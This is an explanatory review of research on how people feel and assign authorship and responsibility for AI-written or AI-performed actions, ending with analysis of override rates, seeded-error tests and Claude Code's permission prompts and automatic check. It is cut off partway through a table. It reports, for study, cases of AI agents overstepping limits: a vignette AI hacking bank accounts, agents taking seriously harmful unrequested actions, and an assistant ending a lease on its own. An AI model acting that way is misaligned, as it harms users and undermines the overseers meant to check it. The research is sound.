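Researchers can ask people whether a text or picture an AI made for them feels like their own, and can also observe whether they put their name on it. The two can differ. Someone who buys a birthday card with a verse inside signs it without feeling that they wrote the verse, and nobody considers this dishonest.

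### The AI ghostwriter effect

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, had 30 people each produce four postcards from New York and publish them on a blog-style website. Participants wrote one themselves. The language model GPT-3 wrote the other three, and participants had a different amount of influence over each.

| Method | What the participant did | Control she felt over the content |
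|---|---|---|
| Writing | Wrote 100 to 200 words | Most |
| Editing | Could change up to 30 words of the AI's draft | Less than with writing |
| Choosing | Picked one of three AI drafts | Less than with editing |
| Getting | Took the only draft | Not reliably different from choosing |

Participants then marked who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI". They placed all three AI postcards much closer to "AI" than the one they had written, with no reliable differences among the three. But when they filled in a blank author field on the website, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for any given method. Most entered their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people don't feel that the text is theirs but publish it without crediting the AI.

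Asking who a text "should" belong to is an imperfect measure of felt authorship, because it invites an opinion about who deserves the rights. A blank author field is ambiguous too, because it doesn't show whether the person meant to hide the AI's role. Some participants saw the AI as a tool and may not have thought to name it, just as they wouldn't name their word processor. Another thought that people would be offended to learn that the sender couldn't be bothered to write.

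In a second experiment, 96 people had to take a single draft and chose the author from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3". This time 74 per cent (71 people) named the AI, compared with at most 23 per cent in the first experiment, so the effect may depend largely on the form people fill in. But everyone also published a postcard supposedly written by a human called Sasha, which may also have contributed by making them think about credit. Even then, attributing ownership to the AI correlated only weakly (0.24) with naming it as an author.

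Draxler and colleagues also conclude that people credit a human ghostwriter more readily than an AI, since 79 participants credited the human, eight more than credited the AI. That conclusion is shaky because the test result they report, 31.92, is impossibly large. They used McNemar's test, which is based only on the people who credited one ghostwriter and not the other, and with a difference of eight people its result can't exceed 8.

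### Help with one sentence at a time

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) found in *Who Owns the Text?* that people can feel less ownership of a text even when they write most of it themselves. Their 176 participants wrote an email without help, a proposal with an AI's suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. The AI offered one sentence at a time, only when asked, and supplied about 30 per cent of the words in the assisted texts.

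Compared with the email, participants felt 1.03 points less ownership of the proposal and 0.85 points less ownership of the cover letter on a seven-point scale. The kind of text could explain some of this difference, because the email was the only text participants wrote without AI. The study also didn't ask participants whom they would name as the author, so it supports only half of the ghostwriter effect, the loss of ownership.

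The two studies had different results on whether people feel more ownership when the AI writes in their own style. Half of Zhang's participants supplied a writing sample for the AI to imitate, and they felt 0.43 points more ownership than the others. Draxler and colleagues trained GPT-3 on some participants' own texts and found no such increase, but with only about 15 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

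The people who got personalized suggestions in Zhang's study may have felt more ownership partly because they had supplied a sample, however well the AI matched their style. Nobody else in that study supplied one, whereas all of Draxler's participants supplied texts and believed that the AI was imitating them, even when it wasn't.

### Suggested replies at work

In *Who Wrote this?*, Wenker (2023) asked 346 employees of two German companies to answer twelve work emails by picking a short suggested reply or typing their own. One group saw suggestions written by employees, another saw suggestions from an AI, and a third saw the AI's suggestions but had only a few seconds to answer.

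| Group | Tone of the suggestions (−1 to +1) | Tone of the answers | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human suggestions | 0.36 | 0.47 | 92% |
| AI suggestions | 0.55 | 0.58 | 87% |
| AI suggestions, little time | 0.55 | 0.64 | 83% |

People gave more positive answers when the suggestions were more positive. Wenker interprets this as a loss of agency, in which suggestions steer people without their noticing. But people accepted most of the suggestions, so their answers would have been more positive even if each person had picked the reply closest to what they already wanted to say.

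Participants were also selective about the suggestions they accepted. People in a hurry accepted fewer, especially when answering an email that asked two questions, where acceptance fell from 70 to 54 per cent. Wenker thinks they preferred typing a quick answer to considering suggestions that didn't quite fit.

Some participants typed a suggestion word for word into the box for their own replies, although they could have selected it. Wenker sees this as resistance to losing agency. The experiment measured agency by the tone of the answers, on the grounds that people can feel in control while a suggestion is influencing them. It therefore can't show whether participants felt that the replies they selected were less their own than the ones they typed.

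### When a lion turns into a fox

*Who did it?* (Didion, Wolski and colleagues, 2024) studied pictures instead of text. Its 28 participants clicked on AI-generated images of lions and people, and each image changed a fraction of a second later. In the "realistic" images, the face moved to match the click. In the "changed" images, it also became a different face. For example, a lion could turn into a fox. The "distorted" images warped the face, and the "abstract" ones left only shapes, colours and textures.

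Participants' ratings of how strongly they felt they had created each image were highest for the realistic images and lowest for the abstract ones. Binding, the indirect measure based on time estimates, was instead strongest for the abstract images, although the difference from the realistic ones was not reliable.

The ratings fit Wegner's idea that people feel like the author of a result when it matches what they had in mind. Participants may instead have judged only how much the picture had changed. Either way, the ratings didn't reflect how much people had contributed, since their contribution was always the same: one click within a marked area.

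Didion and colleagues suggest that the abstract images may have produced more binding because they caught people's attention or aroused them, which can affect how long a gap seems. This explanation is more plausible than that people felt most agency over the images they could least have predicted.

The researchers also found no difference in binding between the realistic and changed images. They conclude that an AI can add things the user didn't ask for without disrupting her sense of agency. But people said they felt less like the creator of changed images, such as the fox, than of realistic ones, such as the lion, and a designer who looked only at binding would miss this. The study also had 28 people, so it could have missed a small difference in binding.

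### Choosing, editing and approving

In the postcard experiment, people felt more in control when they could edit a draft than when they could only choose one, but they didn't feel reliably more ownership. Control and ownership were only weakly related. After adjustment for the method used, a control rating ten points closer to "me" on the 100-point scale went with an ownership rating only about two points closer. The experiment didn't quite test approval, because people who got a single draft couldn't refuse to publish it.

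Other research has found clearer differences. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews earlier work in which people felt more ownership when the AI edited their text than when it wrote the text for them. In that work, people also felt more ownership when they inserted the AI's suggestions by hand than when the suggestions were inserted automatically, and when they wrote longer prompts.

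Unlike writing a longer prompt, inserting a suggestion by hand gives the user no more say over the content, but the effort alone may make the words feel more like the user's own. This could be why some employees in Wenker's study retyped replies they could have selected.

When a person contributes probably matters too. *TombWriter* (2026), which presents a tool for writing stories with AI, cites research suggesting that writers' sense of ownership comes mainly from planning, when they decide what the story is. It also cites evidence that people who refine an AI's draft tend to stay close to it. Editing may therefore do little for felt authorship if the draft already determines what the text says. This could also explain why a participant in Wang and Pushkarna's study of clarifying questions felt no ownership despite choosing from the AI's options at every step.

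People therefore probably feel more authorship when they decide what a text should say than when they choose between finished drafts or approve one. However, none of these experiments directly compared planning a text with approving one.

### Credit and blame

According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that someone who writes with an AI's help is open to blame if things go wrong but doesn't deserve matching praise if they go well. One reason to agree is that praise usually requires skill or effort, while carelessness can be enough for blame.

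This argument is about what users deserve, which may differ from what they feel. Surveys of observers don't establish what users feel either. For example, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in four countries to judge users of AI, not themselves.

Users might take credit for successes and blame the machine for failures. *Who did it?* describes an experiment by Tajima and colleagues in which people tended to attribute correct actions to themselves and incorrect ones to the system. But in the later game-character experiment by Didion and colleagues, people who let the computer pick a direction took little credit even when its choice won them points. Perhaps people take credit for a good result only if they can plausibly say they were aiming for it.

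*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, notes that users of language models report feeling less responsible for the ideas they generate. They may mean only that the ideas came from somewhere else, and might still accept responsibility for using them.

Zhang's ownership scale averaged a question about responsibility with three others about personal ownership, personal connection and emotional connection. If scores on those three fell by about 1.4 points each, the average would fall by 1.03 even if people felt just as responsible as before.

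Signing a message doesn't show whether someone who claims a good message as her own would also accept a bad one as hers either, because people usually sign before they know how the reader will react. To find out, researchers would have to ask her again after the reader has replied.

### Whose words, and whose decision?

If a tenant tells her AI assistant to email her landlord notice that she is moving out, she will probably feel that the decision was hers, even if the wording doesn't feel like her own. We can't tell much about either feeling from her name at the bottom of the email, since people routinely sign such emails.

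She could also take more responsibility for the decision than for the wording. If the landlord compliments her on a thoughtful letter, she may feel awkward accepting the praise. If he finds the letter rude, she may say that the assistant wrote it and still apologize. But if he is upset that she is leaving, she can't blame the assistant's choice of words, because leaving was her decision.

If ending the lease was the assistant's idea, the email might sound like her and still not feel like her decision. Zhang's finding about personal style may therefore matter for a cover letter but not for an action whose main effect doesn't depend on style. The questions about emotional connection also fit this case poorly, because few people want to feel emotionally connected to a notice ending their lease.

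Participants published every postcard themselves, so the experiments also did not test cases where the AI acts unless the user vetoes it in time, or acts first and reports afterward.

The postcards also had no practical consequences. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that an author must be able to defend a work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. The tenant can explain her email to the landlord and apologize for its tone, but by the time she retracts it, it may be too late to save her home.

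## Whom do others blame, and when is the user in fact responsible?

A landlord who receives an unwelcome email that an AI sent for a user could blame the user, the AI or both. Researchers have asked observers to divide responsibility between people and AI in comparable cases. The AI's involvement reduced the blame on the human in some experiments and increased it in others.

### A warning system in a car

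Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied an AI that only gives advice. In their study, 746 people read about a driver whose AI assistant gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were, from −100 to 100.

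When the driver crashed, participants rated him 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active than if it was inactive, and rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still held the driver more responsible than the assistant, by 68 points. When he avoided the crash, an active assistant lowered his responsibility rating by 43 points and raised the assistant's by 137, making the two about equal. Yet participants in every group described the assistant as a tool, and people don't usually hold tools responsible.

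Longin and colleagues suggest that people see advisers as more in control of good outcomes than of bad ones, a bias that earlier research found with human advisers. But giving the assistant more credit than blame may not be a bias, because a warning probably helped if the user narrowly avoided a crash, and at worst failed to help if the user crashed.

In a second study, 194 people read about a crash in a car with a warning system that didn't use AI. They held this device no more responsible when it was active. They rated the driver 17 points less responsible when the device was active, but Longin and colleagues don't treat this as a reliable effect, although their confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. There is therefore good evidence that people hold a device more responsible when it uses AI, but weaker evidence that they hold the driver less responsible only when the device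 uses AI.

### An AI partner or a human partner

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. One member was a human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. An internal audit found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story indicated which member had made it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more to the first human. The last column gives the effect size *d*, which is the difference between the AI and human conditions measured in standard deviations.

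| Study | Person judged | With an AI partner | With a human partner | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

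(The paper also prints the 64.6 as 65.6, but only the lower figure fits its other statistics.)

In every comparison, participants gave a person a larger share of the responsibility when that person's partner was an AI rather than a human colleague, even when they were judging themselves. In the first study, they took slightly less than half of the responsibility with an AI partner, but this was still more than they took with a human colleague. All participants imagined a job at a bank, and Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister the studies.

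The researchers think people hold the human responsible because they see the AI as less free to choose what it does. In the second study, having an AI partner raised the human's share of responsibility by 12.2 points, and differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 of those points. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy instead of varying it, so they can't be sure that it affected how people assigned responsibility.

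How much of a mind participants saw in their partner did not explain the effect. It did matter in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), where 180 people divided responsibility for incidents such as an unfair distribution of vaccines, though the user was not one of the options. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more of the responsibility and the company less. Even so, the AI received only 8 per cent on average, compared with 40 per cent for the programmers and 35 per cent for the company.

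### When the AI chooses to break the law

In the bank studies, nobody knew who had made the mistake. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants who had done what. In their story, an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user named Henry Brown, who wants money for a political campaign. Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

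| What Brown did | Blame on Brown | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Told it to "generate money quickly" | 50 | 74 |
| Only told it about his plans and his need for money | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the AI more than they blamed Brown when it had chosen the illegal means itself. But they blamed Brown just as much when he had asked for nothing as when he had given a harmless instruction. Participants may also have disagreed with each other even though their ratings averaged 50. In an earlier version of the experiment with the harmless instruction, the standard deviation for blame on the user was 35 points, so some participants probably blamed him heavily and others hardly at all.

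Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. The AI got about 25 points of blame for its instruction, half of what Brown got for giving the same instruction. The person got 94 for the hacking, compared with 74 for the AI when it did the hacking.

Blame on the user, Brown, also depended on who else was in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests, participants blamed Brown less but rated the AI about the same. When they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, blame on Brown fell from 50 to 28, even though he had given the same instruction.

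### Approving and being able to step in

The most relevant question for a user with a veto window is whether observers treat her differently from someone who must approve. A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, reports an experiment on this in which 260 people read about an AI that sorts hospital patients by urgency. The AI wrongly gives one patient low priority, and the patient dies. In one version a nurse must authorise the AI's decisions, in another she steps in only when necessary, and in a third she has no control once the system is running.

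Participants considered the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorise the decisions or could only step in, and much less responsible when she had no control. Their ratings of the AI were effectively the same in all three versions.

If that applies to the lease, the landlord will blame the tenant about as much for an email she failed to stop as for one she approved. Similar blame may be fair to the nurse, who was presumably at work and could have checked the patient either way, but it would be less fair to a tenant who never saw the announcement.

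### Why the results differ

The car and bank findings can both be true because the studies use different baselines. Suppose observers rate the tenant's responsibility for a rude email at 90 if she wrote it herself, 60 if her AI assistant wrote it, and 50 if a human secretary did. The AI has then lowered her responsibility compared with acting alone, as in the car study, and raised it compared with having a human helper, as in the bank studies.

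The choice of scale matters too. Suppose observers rate blame on separate scales, giving the tenant and her secretary 50 each in one case, and the tenant 50 and her AI assistant 30 in another. They blame the tenant equally in both cases. On a slider that divides responsibility between the two, however, her share rises from 50% to about 63% (50 out of 80). This is close to the shares the human employees received in the bank studies, so those results might mean only that people blame an AI less than they would blame a colleague.

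Observers can blame the AI for a harmful choice when they know that the AI made it, as in the hacking story. If they know only that a team went wrong, they seem to assume by default that the human was in charge. A landlord who doesn't know about the assistant has even less information.

### What makes someone responsible for not stopping an AI

Observers can be wrong, so their blame doesn't establish that the tenant is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means a person has to know the particular facts, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, add that being "in the loop" isn't enough, because a person may be able to press a button but lack the information, options or psychological capacity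 to use it well.

Applied to an override, these requirements come to five conditions, if one also counts the right to use it.

| Condition | What the tenant needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know that the email ends her lease and will go out unless she stops it | The announcement says only "Message scheduled" |
| Time | To be able to read it, think and respond before it goes out | The announcement arrives while she is on a flight |
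| Competence | To be able to judge the email and work the controls | She doesn't realise that "snooze" hides the announcement without delaying the email |
| A real alternative | To be able to bring about something better by stopping it | Her notice is due that night and she can't send another |
| Authority | To be entitled to stop it | Her lodger sees the announcement on her phone, but the lease isn't his |

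If all five conditions hold, letting the email go out is her choice, and she has to answer for it. If one is missing through no fault of her own, being able to stop the email doesn't make her responsible. Most of the conditions can be met to different degrees, so she can be more or less responsible.

The difficult cases are those in which the tenant could easily have met a condition but didn't. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that people tend to passively accept what automated systems propose. That explains why she might stop reading announcements, but it doesn't excuse her if she had ten minutes, a clear message and nothing else to do.

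### Can it be nobody's fault?

Matthias thinks that sometimes nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. Normally a manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and the operator who starts it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. But a learning machine can change its own rules while it is running, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.

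Matthias gives the example of a vehicle on Mars. Suppose a technician steers it from Earth during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If it falls into a hole, nobody is to blame. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned about the terrain since landing, and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused this, and the programmer can say the software was sound. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where no one can justly take the blame for what a machine did.

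One reply is that users are responsible because they decided to use the machine. *In the loop, out of sync* describes an argument by Köhler and colleagues that the ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover most supposed gaps in responsibility. A reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and a negligent one overlooks a risk she should have noticed. A driver who falls asleep is responsible for the crash if he set off exhausted, even though he couldn't steer while asleep. Likewise, a tenant may have been careless to let an assistant send important emails while she slept, even though she had no control over the particular email it sent.

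Defenders of the responsibility gap answer that nobody can predict what a learning system will do. Gaps will be common if responsibility requires the tenant to have foreseen this particular email, but rare if it is enough that she should have foreseen an email of this kind. The less demanding standard is more plausible because people already apply it elsewhere. For example, they hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite even if the owner didn't know which visitor the dog would bite.

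But this reply works only if the tenant was responsible for her decision to delegate. She must have had some reason to think that the assistant might end her lease, and some choice about letting it. Even then, she may be responsible only for setting up the assistant carelessly, not for deciding to leave her flat. And if she and the company both took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, as with the technician in the sandstorm.

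### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent such gaps through design. They first had autonomous weapons in mind but also discuss self-driving cars. They set two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control". Under the tracking condition, a system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, that person has to understand the system's capabilities, limitations and likely effects.

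*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that meaningful human control depends less on a causal connection than on whether the system's behaviour changes with its controllers' reasons, which is called the tracking condition. The assistant that ended the tenant's lease after her job offer fell through failed this condition, and would have failed it even with a working stop button. An assistant that would have held the email back because the offer had fallen through could meet the condition even while she was asleep.

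The tracing condition fails if neither the tenant nor anyone at the company understood that "take care of the move" would allow the assistant to end a lease. If an engineer understood this and the tenant didn't, the condition may hold, but it traces responsibility to the engineer. An assistant can therefore be under meaningful human control without its user being responsible for what it does.

### Blame for the nearest person

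In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. She describes how people can wrongly assign responsibility to a person who had little control over the system. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected, according to a summary of her idea by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

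Case studies can't show how often this happens, but a second hospital experiment, with 520 people, had a similar result. When the AI failed the tracking and tracing conditions, participants put more blame on the hospital's IT staff and board, who had designed and commissioned it, but didn't blame the nurse any less. People in the first experiment did blame her less when she had no control at all, so the danger is probably greatest for someone whose override is of little use in practice.

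People may even blame themselves unfairly. In a study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants assigned themselves more responsibility when their partner was an AI, although nothing in the story suggested that they had made the mistake. The researchers warn that employees could be blamed unfairly, especially when the cause lies in the AI model or the wider system.

### Ten minutes in the middle of the night

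Suppose the tenant's job offer has fallen through and she wants to stay in her flat. At 3:10 a.m. her assistant sends a notification that it will email her landlord at 3:20 to end the lease. Her phone is on silent, and she sleeps until seven.

She has the authority to stop the email, and stopping it would save her home. She is competent to do it when awake. But she doesn't know about the email and has no time to act, because the ten minutes begin and end while she is asleep. She didn't decide against pressing "stop", so not pressing it doesn't make her responsible for the email.

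Whether she is responsible on other grounds depends on how the assistant came to run that way. If she chose the ten-minute window herself, knowing that it applied at night and to emails she couldn't take back, she took an unreasonable risk and is responsible for the result. If ten minutes was the company's default and the settings didn't mention nights, the company is mostly responsible. She might share some of the responsibility if the assistant had already sent messages while she slept and she had done nothing about it.

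If the assistant had instead shown her the finished email and its send time at nine in the evening, and she had gone to bed without objecting, she would have had six hours to stop it. The announcement at ten past three would then hardly matter, and she would be about as responsible as if she had approved the email.

Once she wakes up, she is also responsible for what she does next. If she reads the report at seven and the landlord hasn't yet promised the flat to anyone, she can ring him and explain. If she puts off the call until the evening and he finds a new tenant in the afternoon, she is responsible for the delay. She owes him an explanation in any case, since he acted on a message sent in her name, but he may have no good reason to resent her for the message. She could still be legally bound by the notice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal liability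 require only a fairly simple kind of causal control.

### When is it a mistake to feel less responsible?

The sleeping tenant is right to feel less responsible than if she had sent the email herself, provided she wasn't careless in setting up the assistant. The same is true of a user whose only alternative was worse, or who got an unclear announcement of what the assistant was about to do. Their feeling is accurate because they had less control.

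A tenant who read the email, had time to stop it and wanted to stay in her flat is wrong to feel less responsible because the idea came from the assistant or because the company was at fault. Responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people divide among themselves, so two people who could each have prevented a harm may both be fully responsible for it. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed Brown much less once the AI had two parts, though this didn't change what he knew or could have done.

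If she recklessly chose the ten-minute window, she took the risk that cost her the flat, and she is mistaken if she feels no responsibility for that. She needn't feel as though she decided to leave, because she didn't. She would also be mistaken to feel guilty about an email that she could not have expected or stopped.

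## What does an override rate measure?

A company that makes an AI assistant can easily count how often users override it, but it can't see whether they feel responsible for what the assistant does. If a tenant stopped one in ten of the assistant's emails last year and stops one in a hundred now, she may no longer feel answerable for them, or the assistant may have become better at writing them.

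### Two people with the same rate

The override rate is the share of the assistant's actions that the user rejects, stops, changes or reverses. It depends on the share of actions she would object to if she inspected them (*b*), the share of those that she overrides (*h*), and the share of acceptable actions that she overrides (*f*).

If the assistant takes 1,000 actions, 1,000 × *b* of them are unwanted, and she stops a share *h* of those. The other 1,000 × (1 − *b*) are acceptable, and she stops a share *f* of those. Adding the two kinds of override and dividing by 1,000 gives the override rate, *R*:

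*R* = *b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Suppose the tenant's assistant knows her well, so she would object to only 2 per cent of its actions. She stops 95 per cent of these and 1.1 per cent of the acceptable ones. Her flatmate's assistant is much worse, and he would object to 20 per cent of its actions. He stops only 13 per cent of these and 0.5 per cent of the acceptable ones.

| Out of 1,000 actions | Tenant | Flatmate |
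|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions | 20 | 200 |
| Unwanted actions stopped | 19 | 26 |
| Unwanted actions let through | 1 | 174 |
| Acceptable actions stopped | 11 | 4 |
| All overrides | 30 | 30 |

The tenant and her flatmate both have an override rate of about 3 per cent, but unwanted actions that get past her make up 0.1 per cent of her assistant's actions, compared with 17.4 per cent for him. Checking whether the overrides were justified would mislead further by making him look more discerning, since he objected to 26 of the 30 actions he stopped and she objected to only 19 of hers.

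If *b* is known, the override rate sets a minimum for how many unwanted actions get through. They make up *b* − *b* × *h* of all actions, and *b* × *h* can't be larger than *R*, so their share is at least *b* − *R*. If 20 per cent of the flatmate's actions were unwanted, his 3 per cent rate would mean that at least 17 per cent of all his actions were unwanted and got past him. But a log doesn't show *b*, because it depends on what each user wants, and users never inspect many of the actions they let through.

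A falling rate is just as hard to interpret, because either a better assistant or a less careful user can cause it. Suppose the flatmate gets a better assistant, and unwanted actions drop from 20 to 5 per cent of the total. If he is as attentive as before, his override rate falls from 3 to 1.1 per cent, and far fewer unwanted actions get past him. Suppose instead that the tenant stops reading carefully and catches only 13 per cent of unwanted actions, down from 95. Her rate falls from 3 to 1.3 per cent, but the unwanted actions she misses rise from 0.1 to 1.7 per cent of the total.

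### Noticing and acting

Felt responsibility is not in the formula, so given the same proposals and wishes, it can change the override rate only by changing *h* or *f*. A tenant who feels she will have to answer for every email might read more closely and stop more of the bad ones, which raises *h*. She might also stop some good emails to be safe, which raises *f*. In the long run, feeling responsible could even lower her override rate, because she may give the assistant clearer instructions and so have fewer emails to stop.

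To stop an unwanted email, she has to notice the problem and then act. If she notices a share *n* of the unwanted actions and stops a share *a* of those, then *h* = *n* × *a*. Her flatmate could reach his 13 per cent by noticing 13 per cent of the unwanted actions and stopping all of those, or by noticing half and stopping about a quarter of those (0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13), perhaps because he is in a hurry. In the second case he has knowingly let many unwanted actions through, and may feel quite responsible for them.

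Many other things can change *h* and *f* in the same way. Someone who trusts the assistant reads less, and someone without the relevant skill can read every word and still miss the problem. Reading takes effort, which people may save for important tasks, and saying yes can become a habit. Stopping an action is also inconvenient, since the user then has to wait for another attempt or do the job herself. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that how closely they checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

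A single objection can also produce several overrides. If the tenant doesn't want to contact her landlord at all, she may refuse an email, then a text message, then a letter. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that software distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, a persistent assistant will raise her override rate.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use AI agents to write code. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of that code, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action, such as accessing the internet or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, not reliably different. People who carefully review an agent's code presumably still feel answerable for it, so their quick approvals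 don't show that they have stopped feeling responsible for the work.

Developers who knew about the risks did not report closer checking either. Among those aware of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions this way, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They relied on developers' descriptions of their own habits and didn't ask how responsible developers felt for the actions they approved. Le and colleagues did measure a related feeling in their circle game, and found that how often people acted did not predict how much control they felt.

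### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, has a manual mode in which it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published when it made an automatic check the default instead. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

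Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone can't show how many users click without reading, since the tenant in the example stops 95 per cent of unwanted actions and still approves 97 per cent of all actions.

The difference between prompts and plans is more informative because it suggests that users haven't simply become unwilling to say no. All three parts of the formula could contribute. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so *b* is probably higher. A plan in ordinary language is also easier to judge, so users may notice more of its problems. And little is lost by rejecting a plan before the work has begun, so users may reject an acceptable one just to improve it. The people who use plans may also be more careful to begin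 with. People might feel more responsible for a plan than for a command, but the difference could exist even if they didn't.

The 97 per cent covers only actions that Claude Code asked about. If an assistant attempts 1,000 actions, asks about 100 of them and gets three refusals, the user has refused 3 per cent of the prompts but 0.3 per cent of the actions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 reported problems, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, so a count of refused prompts would miss them.

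Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier, lower figure, with users accepting 93 per cent of prompts. If the company counted the same way both times, refusals more than halved, from 7 to 3 per cent. The two percentages don't show how much of any drop came from users becoming careless, the agent proposing fewer things they didn't want, or new rules changing which actions led to a prompt.

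An override rate also gives every action the same weight. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only about 0.8 per cent of the actions of agents built on its models appear to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the tenant stopped every badly formatted calendar entry and missed only the email that ends her lease, her override rate would be almost the same as if she had caught it.

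### Planting a dangerous command

In a seeded error test, researchers plant known bad actions among ordinary ones and count how many of the bad ones the user stops. This measures *h* directly, because the researchers know which actions were bad and don't have to guess whether an approval was a mistake.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran. In all, 143 testers (13.6 per cent) stopped the command. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

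This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because there was clearly something to object to. But the developer ran the study itself and published it in support of replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects. Programmers might read more carefully when their own files are at stake, and less carefully when they don't know that anyone is evaluating them. Some testers may have seen the danger and approved the command anyway because they assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. The results don't distinguish them from the testers who noticed nothing.

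Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6 per cent is an average for the group. It could mean that one tester in seven always catches such commands, or that each tester catches about one in seven. To tell which, the researchers would have had to plant several commands in each session. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent has a similar problem, because it compares different testers. People who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Unless the researchers decided at random when each tester would see the command, those who saw it late may have been hastier from the start. Even so, fatigue or habit could plausibly explain much of the drop.

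Together, the test and the approval rate give only an upper limit on how many of Claude Code's prompts are for unwanted actions. If its users stop 13.6 per cent of unwanted actions and refuse 3 per cent of all prompts, at most 22 per cent of the prompts are for unwanted actions (0.03 ÷ 0.136). The true share could be far lower, because users also refuse some acceptable actions. The calculation assumes that ordinary users catch ordinary unwanted actions as often as paid testers catch a clearly dangerous command.

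Another approach is to look for unwanted actions that got through. Anthropic used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users mostly choose which mode they work in, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the difference may not be due to the type of review alone.

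A seeded error test alone measures *h* but not *f*, so someone who refused every prompt would get a perfect score and never finish any work. Anthropic's automatic check illustrates the trade-off. It is a fast filter followed by a slower review of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far and on 10,000 ordinary actions.

| | Dangerous actions stopped (*h*) | Acceptable actions stopped (*f*) |
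|---|---|---|
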